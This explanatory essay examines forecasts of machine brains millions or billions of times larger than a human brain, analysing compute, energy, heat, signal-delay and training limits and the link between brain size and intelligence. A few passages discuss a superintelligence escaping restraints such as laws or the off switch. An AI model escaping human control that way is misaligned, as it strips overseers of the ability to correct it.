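# Machine brains millions or billions of times larger than ours: what they would mean for humanity

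## What is being imagined, and who imagined it?

An artificial brain, as most writers use the phrase, is a computer system that performs the functions of thinking, whether or not it copies the wiring of a living brain. Since the early 1960s, mathematicians, roboticists, philosophers and, more recently, heads of companies have asked what would happen if people built such systems far larger than the human brain. They usually express the difference as a multiple, such as a thousand, a million or a billion, and one of them went as far as a trillion trillion trillion.

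The speculation makes two assumptions. The first is that somebody builds a machine with a million or a billion times the computing power of a human brain. The second is that the machine's intelligence grows to match, so that it also thinks far better than any person. The first could be true without the second, since a warehouse holding a billion pocket calculators has a great deal of computing power and virtually no intelligence. Yet nearly all the numbers in this literature measure size or computing power. Forecasters count neurons, atoms or chips, calculate a ratio, and then say the machine would be smarter by that ratio. Only a few give a reason why the ratio should apply to intelligence.

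### Superintelligence and its forms

The imagined system is usually called a superintelligence. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from creative work in science to good judgement and dealing with other people. It could run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and perform much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

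Another philosopher, David Chalmers, defined a superintelligence in *The Singularity* (2010) as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Neither definition includes a multiple such as "ten thousand times smarter," which would be hard to justify. Chalmers assumed that intelligence is one thing and that systems can have more or less of it, and he granted that someone might dispute both points. A multiple also requires a scale with a true zero and equal units, like a scale of length, and psychologists have no such scale even for people. IQ scores only rank people against one another.

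In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that together they far outperform any existing thinker across many general fields. It does best on work that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can also do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do things that no other animal can.

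Size would help much more with some of these forms than with others. Suppose engineers already had a program that thought as well as a person. With a million times the computing power, they could run it up to a million times faster or run a million copies side by side, which would give them something like speed or collective superintelligence. It is much less clear that the extra power would improve the quality of its thinking. The guide notes in passing that nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of an intelligence by a particular factor. Bostrom thought each form could eventually build the others, so a fast enough mind, or a large enough group of minds, might work out how to make a better one. But that argument rests on what such minds would invent rather than on their size.

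### Good's last invention

The British statistician I. J. Good set out most of the idea, including the growth in size, in a short essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then reach the level of a human baby, and for a little more money, that of "the baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, Good suggested letting it improve itself, "for example, by becoming larger".

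In an endnote he worried that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might face organisational problems it could not overcome and become "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations for the limits of human brains, such as the difficulty of carrying a heavier head. He guessed that the whole development would arrive in 1978.

Good's better-known paper, from 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that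 it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the whole sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but Chalmers and the organism.earth web page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* left out the condition.

In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good also gave size a role, as he expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". But the machine's skill at design, not its size, drives the intelligence explosion. Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: there will be a machine more intelligent than any human, and if there is, there will soon be one that is vastly more intelligent. An enormous but otherwise unremarkable machine would satisfy neither. Chalmers also distinguished speed from intelligence, and did not count a machine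 as more intelligent if it was only faster. In 2010 he thought software was the main obstacle, so he gave little weight to forecasts based on hardware. Good had thought it more likely than not that the machine would exist before 2000.

### Counting the brain's operations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the retina to estimate how much computing power would be enough to do what one human brain does. According to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), the retina processes about ten images a second, each of about a million points. Robot vision programs use about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100 instructions, or a billion, a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 (a hundred trillion)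 instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

Moravec also had an empirical argument for the second part of the conditional. In thirty years of work on computer vision, machines doing a million instructions a second could follow a white line, those doing ten million could follow complex patches of grey, and those doing a hundred million could follow a road. Ability had increased with computing power, so he wrote in the book excerpted as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. But the evidence covered one kind of task and, as he said, faded out at about ten billion instructions a second. That is a ten-thousandth of his figure for a brain, so the evidence can't show what would happen with the computing power of a million brains.

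The computing power equivalent to one human brain is itself uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled putting it at 10^12 operations a second in the early 1970s, 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. Bostrom instead multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal to get about 10^17, which he regarded as close to an upper limit. That is a thousand times Moravec's 1990s figure, so a machine equal to a million brains by Moravec's estimate would equal only a thousand by Bostrom's.

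AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs a calculation from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, which compares computers with all living human brains combined. Kurzweil estimated that those brains together perform 10^26 operations a second. By the mid-2040s, he reckoned, a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power, and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of the whole human race. He called this the Singularity and dated it to 2045. Kurzweil conceded that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", but he expected brain science to supply the software in time. AI Impacts objects that nothing in the argument makes a factor of a billion special. Kurzweil also predicted that each year's new machines would match all human brains in the early 2030s, so the upheaval should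 presumably come then.

Kurzweil's total for humanity, about 10^26 operations a second, works out at roughly 10^16 for each person. A machine a billion times the size of one brain would perform 10^25, about a tenth of what humanity already has spread across billions of brains. If such a machine outclassed humanity, the cause would have to be its speed, the way its parts work together, or the quality of its thinking, rather than the amount of computing in it.

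An earlier essay, Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), also uses a number for hardware as a measure of intelligence. It imagined scientists "a million times more intelligent" who also worked a million times faster, and concluded that an hour would bring a century of progress. A million hours is about 114 years, so the century comes from speed alone, and the extra intelligence doesn't enter the calculation. In the version that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes, Kurzweil expects people to "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with their machines.

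### De Garis and the artilects

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who built artificial neural networks in Belgium, the United States and China, took the arithmetic further than anyone else. He called his imagined machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. His conference paper *The Artilect War* is the fullest short statement of his case.

The sum begins with a human brain. It has 10^11 neurons, each connected to about 10^4 others, and each connection signals at no more than about 10 bits a second:

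10^11 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^16 bits a second.

A machine that fits in the hand would contain about 10^24 atoms. If each atom stored one bit and could switch in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), the machine would process about 10^39 bits a second. De Garis wrote 10^40, which is a trillion trillion times the brain's figure. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10^52 bits a second, or 10^36 times the brain's figure.

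These figures are rough, even given their own assumptions. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), an essay for a general audience, gives the asteroid 10^55 instead, but the number of atoms and switching time stated there imply 10^51. This ten-thousandfold error doesn't affect the later argument, which requires only that the number be very large.

Just after the arithmetic, de Garis wrote that the artilect could be godlike "if the artilect can be made intelligent, using neuroscience principles". He had been blunter in the essay, where he said that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence", although he held that they are prerequisites. Colleagues had accused him of forgetting the difference, and he answered them in a draft of his book *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001). He argued that nature builds intelligent, conscious creatures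 out of molecules every time a baby grows, so it can be done, and science can copy the method. He expected molecule-sized robots to reveal the brain's circuits, leading to an "intelligence theory" that would explain why Einstein's brain was better than most and let engineers go further.

A baby is fair proof that matter can think at the human level, but not that it can think at a level a trillion trillion times higher, since no example of that exists. For everything above the human level, de Garis relied on a theory of intelligence that nobody had developed.

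De Garis's dates depended on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. He extended the trend to one bit per atom by about 2020. No such device existed by then, and ordinary memory chips still use far more than one atom per bit. In 2001 he expected the world to spend "hundreds of trillions of dollars a year" on brain-based computers within ten to twenty years, which is more than the world economy produced in 2021. His own next project was far smaller, with a budget of 3 million yuan over four years for an artificial brain made of 15,000 small network modules.

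De Garis became notorious for forecasting a war that human beings would start. In his scenario, household robots grow cleverer each year, and people begin to ask where this will end. They divide into Cosmists, who want to build artilects as a kind of religious duty, and Terrans, who oppose it because an artilect might one day treat humanity as a pest. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects themselves, and the Terrans lump them in with the Cosmists. Political parties form, followed by assassinations and sabotage. The Terrans have a reason to strike first, because they know it will be too late to fight once artilects exist. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, so they arm themselves.

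De Garis estimated that the war would kill billions by extending a line through the death tolls of the Napoleonic wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars chosen for their high death tolls are weak evidence of a trend, and the same line would predict billions of deaths in any great war of the late 21st century, whatever its cause. The first-strike logic deserves more attention because it could apply even without an artilect, as long as enough people believe that one is coming and that the chance to prevent it will close.

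De Garis used to end his talks with a vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe people out. The audience usually split between 60/40 and 40/60, and de Garis counted himself on both sides. The voters had chosen to attend and had just heard him speak, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion.

### Small brains and goldfish

By 2023 large neural networks existed, so writers could make the argument without asteroids. Two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel published *The White House agrees you have a small brain* in The Intrinsic Perspective. He pointed out that human brains are small for reasons unrelated to thinking: they must run on little energy, grow from a few thousand genes and fit through a birth canal. Artificial networks have no such constraints. Hoel guessed that GPT-4 had about a trillion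 parameters, the adjustable numbers that correspond loosely to synapses, compared with perhaps 100 trillion synapses in a person. He saw no limit to how clever machines could become if engineers gave them brains 10, 100 and then 1,000 times larger than ours, and he wanted governments to cap the growth.

Hoel thus asserted what de Garis had treated as a hypothetical. He argued that nobody had yet seen networks stop improving as they grew and were trained on more data. This was reasonable evidence that the next one or two increases in size would bring further improvement. But by his own count, every network observed so far was smaller than a human brain, so his claim about brains a thousand times larger went far beyond the observations. He also acknowledged that size only partly explains intelligence in animals, since blue whales have enormous brains but are not cleverer than people.

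The best-known numbers today come from Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and a major backer of OpenAI. In 2017 he told a conference in Barcelona that within 30 years a computer would have 1,000 times the IQ of an average person (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). By 2024 he had raised the factor to 10,000 and shortened the timeline to ten years, saying "I am super serious about it" (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*). In June 2026 he told the broadcaster CNBC that he had privately expected it to take four years but had said ten so as not to shock people, and that he now expected two (凤凰网科技, 2026, *“超级智能”两年内到来？*).

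Son told South Korea's president that the 10,000 is the factor by which a human brain exceeds a goldfish's, according to Lee and Hotham (2025), writing for the news agency AFP. With superintelligence, he said, "we will become fish", and the machines "will be 10,000 times smarter than us". The figure is not absurd as a comparison of brains. Moravec put a guppy at a billion operations a second, which makes a human brain worth 100,000 guppies. But Son treats a difference between brains as a difference in smartness. When an interviewer reminded him of the 10,000 in October 2026, he replied that a thousand times smarter was beyond doubt, however one defined it, according to 华尔街见闻, in *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*. Son's number is a figure of speech, since he could cut it by nine tenths and apply it to any definition of smartness.

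### When would it be a new kind of actor?

Almost everyone quoted so far treats a vastly larger mind as unprecedented. They may only mean that it would be very powerful, but empires, churches and companies have been powerful too. To call a machine a new kind of actor, and not just a stronger company or state, we need a criterion that distinguishes them. These writers' disagreements suggest three, though none of the writers proposed them as a test. A machine that meets any one of them will count here as a new kind of actor.

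One feature of the imagined machine brain is that no number of people could understand its thoughts. No single employee understands everything a large company does, but enough people with enough time could work through it. De Garis thought this would not be true of artilects, his term for such machines, and compared an artilect talking to a human with a human talking to a rock. Kurzweil believed that people, despite their limits, can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about what such minds would do.

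The giant machine brain is also imagined as a single agent at the scale of a society. A country of a hundred million people has many brains, but it acts through votes, orders and prices, and its parts work against each other. Good pointed out that machines would not have to confer through "the slow medium of speech", as committees do. If they communicated closely enough, he wrote, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Quartz reported that Son also expects future models to work together like the neurons in a brain.

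The last is that the usual restraints on powerful actors fail against it. These include laws, courts, rival powers, refusal to cooperate and, for machines, the off switch. Good made everything depend on the machine being docile. Kurzweil thought people would lose the "illusion" of having a hand on the plug, yet he expected the new minds to look to us like "transcendent servants". Son has said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous" (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*). In the October interview, he proposed rules for AI like those for cars, which forbid drinking at the wheel and make everyone stop at red lights. Traffic rules work because drivers fear a fine or a crash, and because the police can stop a car.

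## How large is a million human brains, and could one be built?

A machine can meet those conditions only if somebody can build it, and the difficulty depends on which unit they multiply by a million. A million living human brains, at about 1.4 litres each, would fill a little over half an Olympic swimming pool, and a billion would fill a cube 112 metres on a side. One brain runs on about 20 watts, so a million would need 20 megawatts, enough for about 16,000 American homes.

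We can compare the size of a brain with that of an artificial neural network by counting the brain's synapses and the network's parameters. These are a closer match than the neurons in each, because an artificial "neuron" only adds up its inputs and applies a simple rule to the total, while each of a person's roughly 86 billion living neurons does much more. A person has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, so a million brains would correspond to at least 10^20 parameters. Companies seldom disclose the sizes of their best networks, but these probably have trillions of parameters (10^12 to 10^13), fewer than one brain has synapses.

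Most forecasters count operations per second instead. The usual operation is the FLOP, an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine does each second. This figure is easy to look up for a chip but very hard to work out for a brain.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and compared four methods. He gave most weight to one that estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain's mechanisms, in enough detail to do the same tasks. It starts with the synapses. An average neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, and each firing sends a signal, or spike, through its synapses. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and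 100 FLOP to model the effect of each spike at each synapse. One FLOP is enough to add the spike's effect to the receiving neuron, and 100 leaves room for a more detailed synapse that also learns. The range comes from multiplying the low figures together and then the high ones:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes a second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Bostrom's similar figure of 10^17 relied on a firing rate at least a hundred times higher.

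Moravec's calculation from the retina is an example of the second method, which starts with a part of the brain that machines can already imitate and scales up the computing required to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusted it less because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain, and because newer models of retinal cells need more computing than Moravec assumed. Carlsmith discussed a method based on the brain's internal communication only briefly and had not vetted its results.

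The remaining method gives an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. A brain using 20 watts therefore cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. But the true requirement could also be lower than his range, because it is easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that nothing less would do.

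The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain spans a factor of ten thousand. A machine that does 10^21 FLOP/s equals a million brains at 10^15 each, a hundred million at 10^13, or ten thousand at 10^17. If a brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought unlikely, the machine equals one brain. From here on, a brain-equivalent means 10^15 FLOP/s, a figure that is as much a convention as an estimate.

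### The electricity bill

Most analysts use Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as a yardstick. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, gives the chip's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or nearly two brain-equivalents. Chips in real use fall short of their ratings, partly because they spend time waiting for data. If an H100 runs at half its rated speed, it equals about one brain-equivalent.

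Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, roughly 50 times what a human brain needs.

| Machine | FLOP/s | Power at the brain's efficiency | Power on current chips | Energy per year on current chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
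| One brain | 10^15 | 20 W | 1 kW | 8,760 kWh |
| A million brains | 10^21 | 20 MW | 1 GW | 8.8 TWh |
| A billion brains | 10^24 | 20 GW | 1 TW | 8,760 TWh |

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency, and the world generates roughly 31,000 TWh a year. Running a million brains on current chips would take the output of one large power station, which is less than 2% of what data centres already use. A billion brains would take 18 times as much electricity as all data centres, or more than a quarter of the world's supply. If engineers matched the brain's efficiency, a billion brains would need 175 TWh a year, about a third of what data centres use now.

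These figures depend heavily on the 10^15 estimate. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, a billion brains on current chips would need 10 gigawatts, which a rich country could supply. At the high end, they would need 100 terawatts, nearly thirty times the world's electricity generation.

### The chips that already exist

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that 16 million of these were running. So the world already had about 16 million brain-equivalents, or from 160,000 to 1.6 billion across Carlsmith's range.

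Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock of AI computing power grows at the same pace, total sales will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Liang (2026) provides a check on this estimate in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. More than 60 very large sites had the equivalent of 12 million H100s in July 2026, about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a total of 44 million, which is probably too high for July because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

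Single sites are growing even faster. By Epoch AI's count, the largest in August 2024 had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, and the largest in May 2026 had 760,000. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, to reach 1.1 million that July, and by November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* named it the world's largest AI data centre. If Colossus 2 met that forecast, a single site can already do as much arithmetic as a million human brains.

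The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from a million brain-equivalents to a billion in about six years. A site that size would need a terawatt of power on current chips, so either the doubling slows or chips become far more efficient. The plans Epoch AI lists already fall behind the trend. The largest, Meta's Hyperion, is due to reach 3.7 million brain-equivalents at the start of 2028.

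Memory is the plainest obstacle to turning a stock of chips, even on one site, into one brain. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. If each synapse needed just one byte, a brain with 10^14 synapses would need 100 terabytes, or 1,250 H100s. Colossus 2 can do enough arithmetic for about a million brains, but its fast memory would hold fewer than 900. Slower storage could hold the rest, but the processors would sit idle while waiting for it. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of connections in his brain simulation and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

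The owners don't run these chips as one system either. The five developers that Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI) used about 6 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. OpenAI spent about half of its computing that year on answering around a billion users. This means running many copies of the same networks on unrelated requests, rather than running one giant brain. The chips are also spread across countries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

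A brain-equivalent isn't a reliable measure of work. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI's computers could support. Dividing their computing power by 10^15 FLOP/s, or one brain-equivalent, gave about 100,000, but Epoch AI's own method gave about 500 times as many for the same chips.

### Heat and wiring

Physics allows much larger machines than these, though they would be awkward. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg surveyed the limits on computers, including ones larger than planets. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A machine equivalent to a billion brains does 10^24 operations a second, so it would need at least about 3 kilowatts if each operation erased one bit, or 3 megawatts if each erased a thousand. Current chips would use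 a terawatt for the same work, so engineers could make them far more efficient before reaching this limit.

Heat would rule out de Garis's hand-held artilect. If it flipped 10^39 bits a second and erased a bit each time, it would release about 3 × 10^18 watts, more than ten times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The only way to avoid this is reversible computing, in which the machine never erases anything and could run every step backwards. Sandberg thought this possible in principle, but a reversible machine would still have to erase bits when it corrected errors or took in information from an unpredictable world.

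Whatever heat a machine makes has to leave through its surface, and volume grows faster than surface. A ball of radius R that makes P watts in every cubic metre produces (4/3)πR^3P watts in all. Its surface can radiate at most 4πR^2σT^4 watts, where T is its temperature and σ is a physical constant, about 5.67 × 10^-8. Setting the two equal gives the largest radius at which the ball stays below that temperature:

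R = 3σT^4 / P.

Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* sets the maximum temperature at 3,600 kelvin, above which molecular matter melts. At that limit, a ball that produced as much heat per litre as a human brain could have a radius of 2 kilometres, but one packed with chips producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre could have a radius of only 29 centimetres. Cells and ordinary chips would be destroyed well below that temperature. At body temperature, the formula limits a ball of brain tissue to a radius of about 11 centimetres, not much larger than a head.

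Anything bigger needs a fluid to carry the heat out, as blood does in an animal and water does in many data centres, and the pipes take up space. In one design from the same post, a system a kilometre in radius has room for processors in less than 1% of its volume when it runs at full speed. Cutting the speed to 3% of full speed reduces the heat a thousandfold, so processors can fill 86% of the volume and the machine does more computing in total. Building a large machine and running it slowly is therefore a good way to get more raw capacity.

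Wires take up space too. Sandberg illustrated this with a design he called Zeus, a ball of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius and 1.8 times as heavy as the Earth. That is close to the largest possible size, because a ball of solid diamond more than about 9,760 kilometres in radius would collapse under its own weight. Zeus consists of processing nodes, each 0.3 millimetres across and linked to 100 others. Most of the links go to neighbours, but one in a hundred crosses the machine. The number of nodes can grow with the cube of the radius, and the length of the long links grows in proportion to the radius, so the volume of wiring grows with the fourth power of the radius.

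In Zeus the wiring takes up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. All the processing happens in a shell 1,350 metres thick around a planet-sized core of cable. Sandberg gives the number of nodes as 5 × 10^37, but the stated volumes leave room for only about 5 × 10^28. This error doesn't affect the wiring share, because the number of nodes cancels out. By the same formula, wires and nodes would take equal space at a radius of about 4 kilometres, and in a machine the size of a building the wires would take only a few per cent of the space. But Zeus's links are a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide, hundreds of times thinner than the glass fibres that now connect chips, so with present technology wiring would become a problem at much smaller sizes.

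Zeus must also be cold. At 4 kelvin, just above the temperature of deep space, it can shed only 10 gigawatts of heat, about ten times as much as the million-brain machine in the table, so nearly all its computing would have to be reversible. In the later post, Sandberg concluded that asteroid-sized computers would be far easier to build, and that planet-sized ones would have to use reversible computing or consist mostly of passive storage.

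### Signal delay

No signal can travel faster than light, which limits how large a machine can be if its parts must keep in step. Sandberg measured the problem with a latency ratio, the time a signal takes to cross a thinking system divided by the time of one local processing step:

S = L / (v × t).

The ratio L/(vt) compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time one of its parts takes to complete a step, where L is the length of the system, v is the speed of its signals and t is the duration of a step. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long and its fast nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal crosses it in about a millisecond. A neuron's step also takes about a millisecond, so the ratio is about 1. At a ratio of 1,000, each part would complete a thousand steps in the time a signal took to arrive from the far side.

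Although single neurons are fast, a human mind takes a tenth of a second or more to act as a whole. In 100 milliseconds light travels 30,000 kilometres, so that is how large a mind could be and still think as a unit at human speed. It could be more than twice as wide as the Earth. But if the mind works k times faster, it has only 1/k as much time to pass signals around:

L = 30,000 km / k.

A mind a thousand times faster than ours could be at most 30 kilometres across. At a million times faster the limit is 30 metres, and at a billion times it is 3 centimetres. These limits fall by a third if signals travel through glass fibre, and by half if a part has to send a request and wait for the reply.

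A million brains working side by side at human speed could therefore be spread across many buildings and continents. One brain running a million times faster needs the same 10^21 FLOP/s, but it must fit within 30 metres. On current chips it would produce a gigawatt of heat in that space, about five times as much per cubic metre as a living brain. Engineers might manage the cooling, but speeding up each step would be harder. The millisecond a neuron takes for each step would have to shrink to a nanosecond, which is about two clock cycles on an H100. Present neural networks need far more cycles than that to pass a signal from one layer to the next.

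In a computer running at 10 gigahertz, light travels just over an inch between steps. The physicist Frank Wilczek inferred from this, in a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), that powerful thinkers whose parts have to exchange up-to-date information can't be spread much wider than that. He argued that an advanced civilisation that wanted to be "both quick-witted and coherent" would keep its technology small, which might help explain why astronomers have not found one.

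Wilczek's inch applies only if every part needs fresh information from every other part at every step, and brains don't work that way. Sandberg pointed out that people react quickly because small, fast systems in the brain do most of the work alone, and slower systems step in when necessary. He guessed that a much larger mind could add more levels of the same kind. Companies already train single networks across sites about a kilometre across, even though a signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel that far in fibre, or about 10,000 ticks of a chip's clock. They manage this by giving each chip plenty to do between messages. So a giant machine is compatible with the speed of light, as long as it doesn't have to be both fast and tightly connected throughout. The delays may, however, make it many minds rather than one.

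### Training one very large network

Enough chips to run a giant network may not be enough to train it. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10^10 it needs to classify a picture.

For language models there is a rule of thumb, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022. The best use of a fixed computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) for every parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a network with N parameters needs

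6 × N × 20N = 120N^2 FLOP.

Suppose SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2, at the size Epoch AI projected, to train one network for three months at half the site's rated speed. The site would do about 8.6 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to train a network of 8.5 trillion parameters. That is less than a tenth of the number of synapses in one human brain, even though the site could do as much arithmetic as a million brains.

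The computing needed to train a network grows with the square of its size. Training one with 10^14 parameters, the low estimate for a single brain, would occupy Colossus 2 for about 35 years. A network a million times larger would take a trillion times longer. In practice, a company wouldn't give a whole site to one run. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

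Data would run short at about the same point. By the rule of thumb, the 8.5-trillion-parameter network needs 170 trillion tokens. Three months on Hyperion in 2028 would be enough to train a network with 16 trillion parameters, which would need about 310 trillion tokens. The single-brain network would need 2,000 trillion. People have written only a few hundred trillion tokens of public text. Developers can add images, video and text written by other models, and they can use reinforcement learning, in which a system generates its own data by making attempts and learning from the results. Many large networks also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computing. The rule describes the most economical way to spend a budget, so a company could train a far larger network on far less text, but it would expect a worse result for the money.

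Communication between chips is a separate limit. No single chip can hold a network of this size, so engineers split it across many chips and run many copies of the split network on different data. After each batch of data, the copies have to average the updates they have computed. With 8.5 trillion parameters at two bytes each, every copy contributes 17 terabytes to each exchange. Adding more copies allows larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra data hardly improves each update. The run still needs a long series of updates, and each has to wait for the exchange. Faster links and more memory help. Bogaart and colleagues report that the speed at which chips run finished networks can improve much more than their FLOP/s ratings suggest, and Epoch AI now publishes an index that takes both into account.

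These calculations assume that engineers keep training networks roughly as they do now. A human brain learns with much less computation. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP over twenty years of childhood and adolescence, which Colossus 2 could do in ten minutes. This figure understates the computation behind human learning, because a baby starts with whatever evolution built into it, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to reproduce that. But if researchers found a learning method even a thousandth as efficient as the brain's, Colossus 2 would need about a week to train a network with as many parameters as a brain has synapses.

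## Do bigger brains make cleverer animals and people?

A single computing site may already do as much arithmetic as a million human brains, but that matters little if intelligence doesn't increase with size. Biologists have long tried to relate the weight of animals' brains to what the animals can do. Among mammals, brains range from less than a tenth of a gram in the smallest shrews to about eight kilograms in the sperm whale.

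### Elephants and whales

An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human one. To find out what the extra weight contains, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cut half the brain of one male elephant into 381 pieces and ground them up in detergent (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). This destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei floating in liquid. Stirring spreads the nuclei evenly, so the researchers could use a stain to pick out the neurons' nuclei, count them in a few drops and calculate the number of neurons in the whole piece.

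Doubling the total gave 257 billion neurons for the elephant, compared with an average of 86 billion in people. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The team guessed that elephants need the extra neurons there to steer their trunks. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer responsible for much of perception, planning and reasoning, had only 5.6 billion. A human cortex has 16.3 billion, though it weighs less than half as much.

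Herculano-Houzel attributes human intelligence to people having more cortical neurons than any other animal. Gorillas and orangutans have about 9 billion, and chimpanzees 6 to 8 billion. This ranking is suggestive but weak evidence by itself, because researchers have also tried brain weight, brain weight relative to the body, and the folding of the cortex, and they tend to drop a measure when it fails to put people first.

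Brain weight is a poor guide because different groups of mammals pack their neurons differently. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) uses formulas that predict the number of cortical neurons from brain mass. The number rises with brain mass to the power 0.933 in primates, but only 0.6 in whales and hoofed animals such as giraffes. By these formulas, a brain ten times heavier would have 8.6 times as many cortical neurons in a primate and four times as many in a whale. Even the primate formula predicts too many for people, at 24.5 billion.

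Researchers disagree about how many cortical neurons whales have. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 3.2 billion in one minke whale, but an earlier team had estimated 12.8 billion by counting cells in thin slices under a microscope. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) reports an average of 37.2 billion in ten long-finned pilot whales, based on the slice method. The formula for whales predicts only about 3 billion in a closely related species. Mortensen's average is almost twice the team's figure for people, and the team concluded that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain why people are cleverer than whales.

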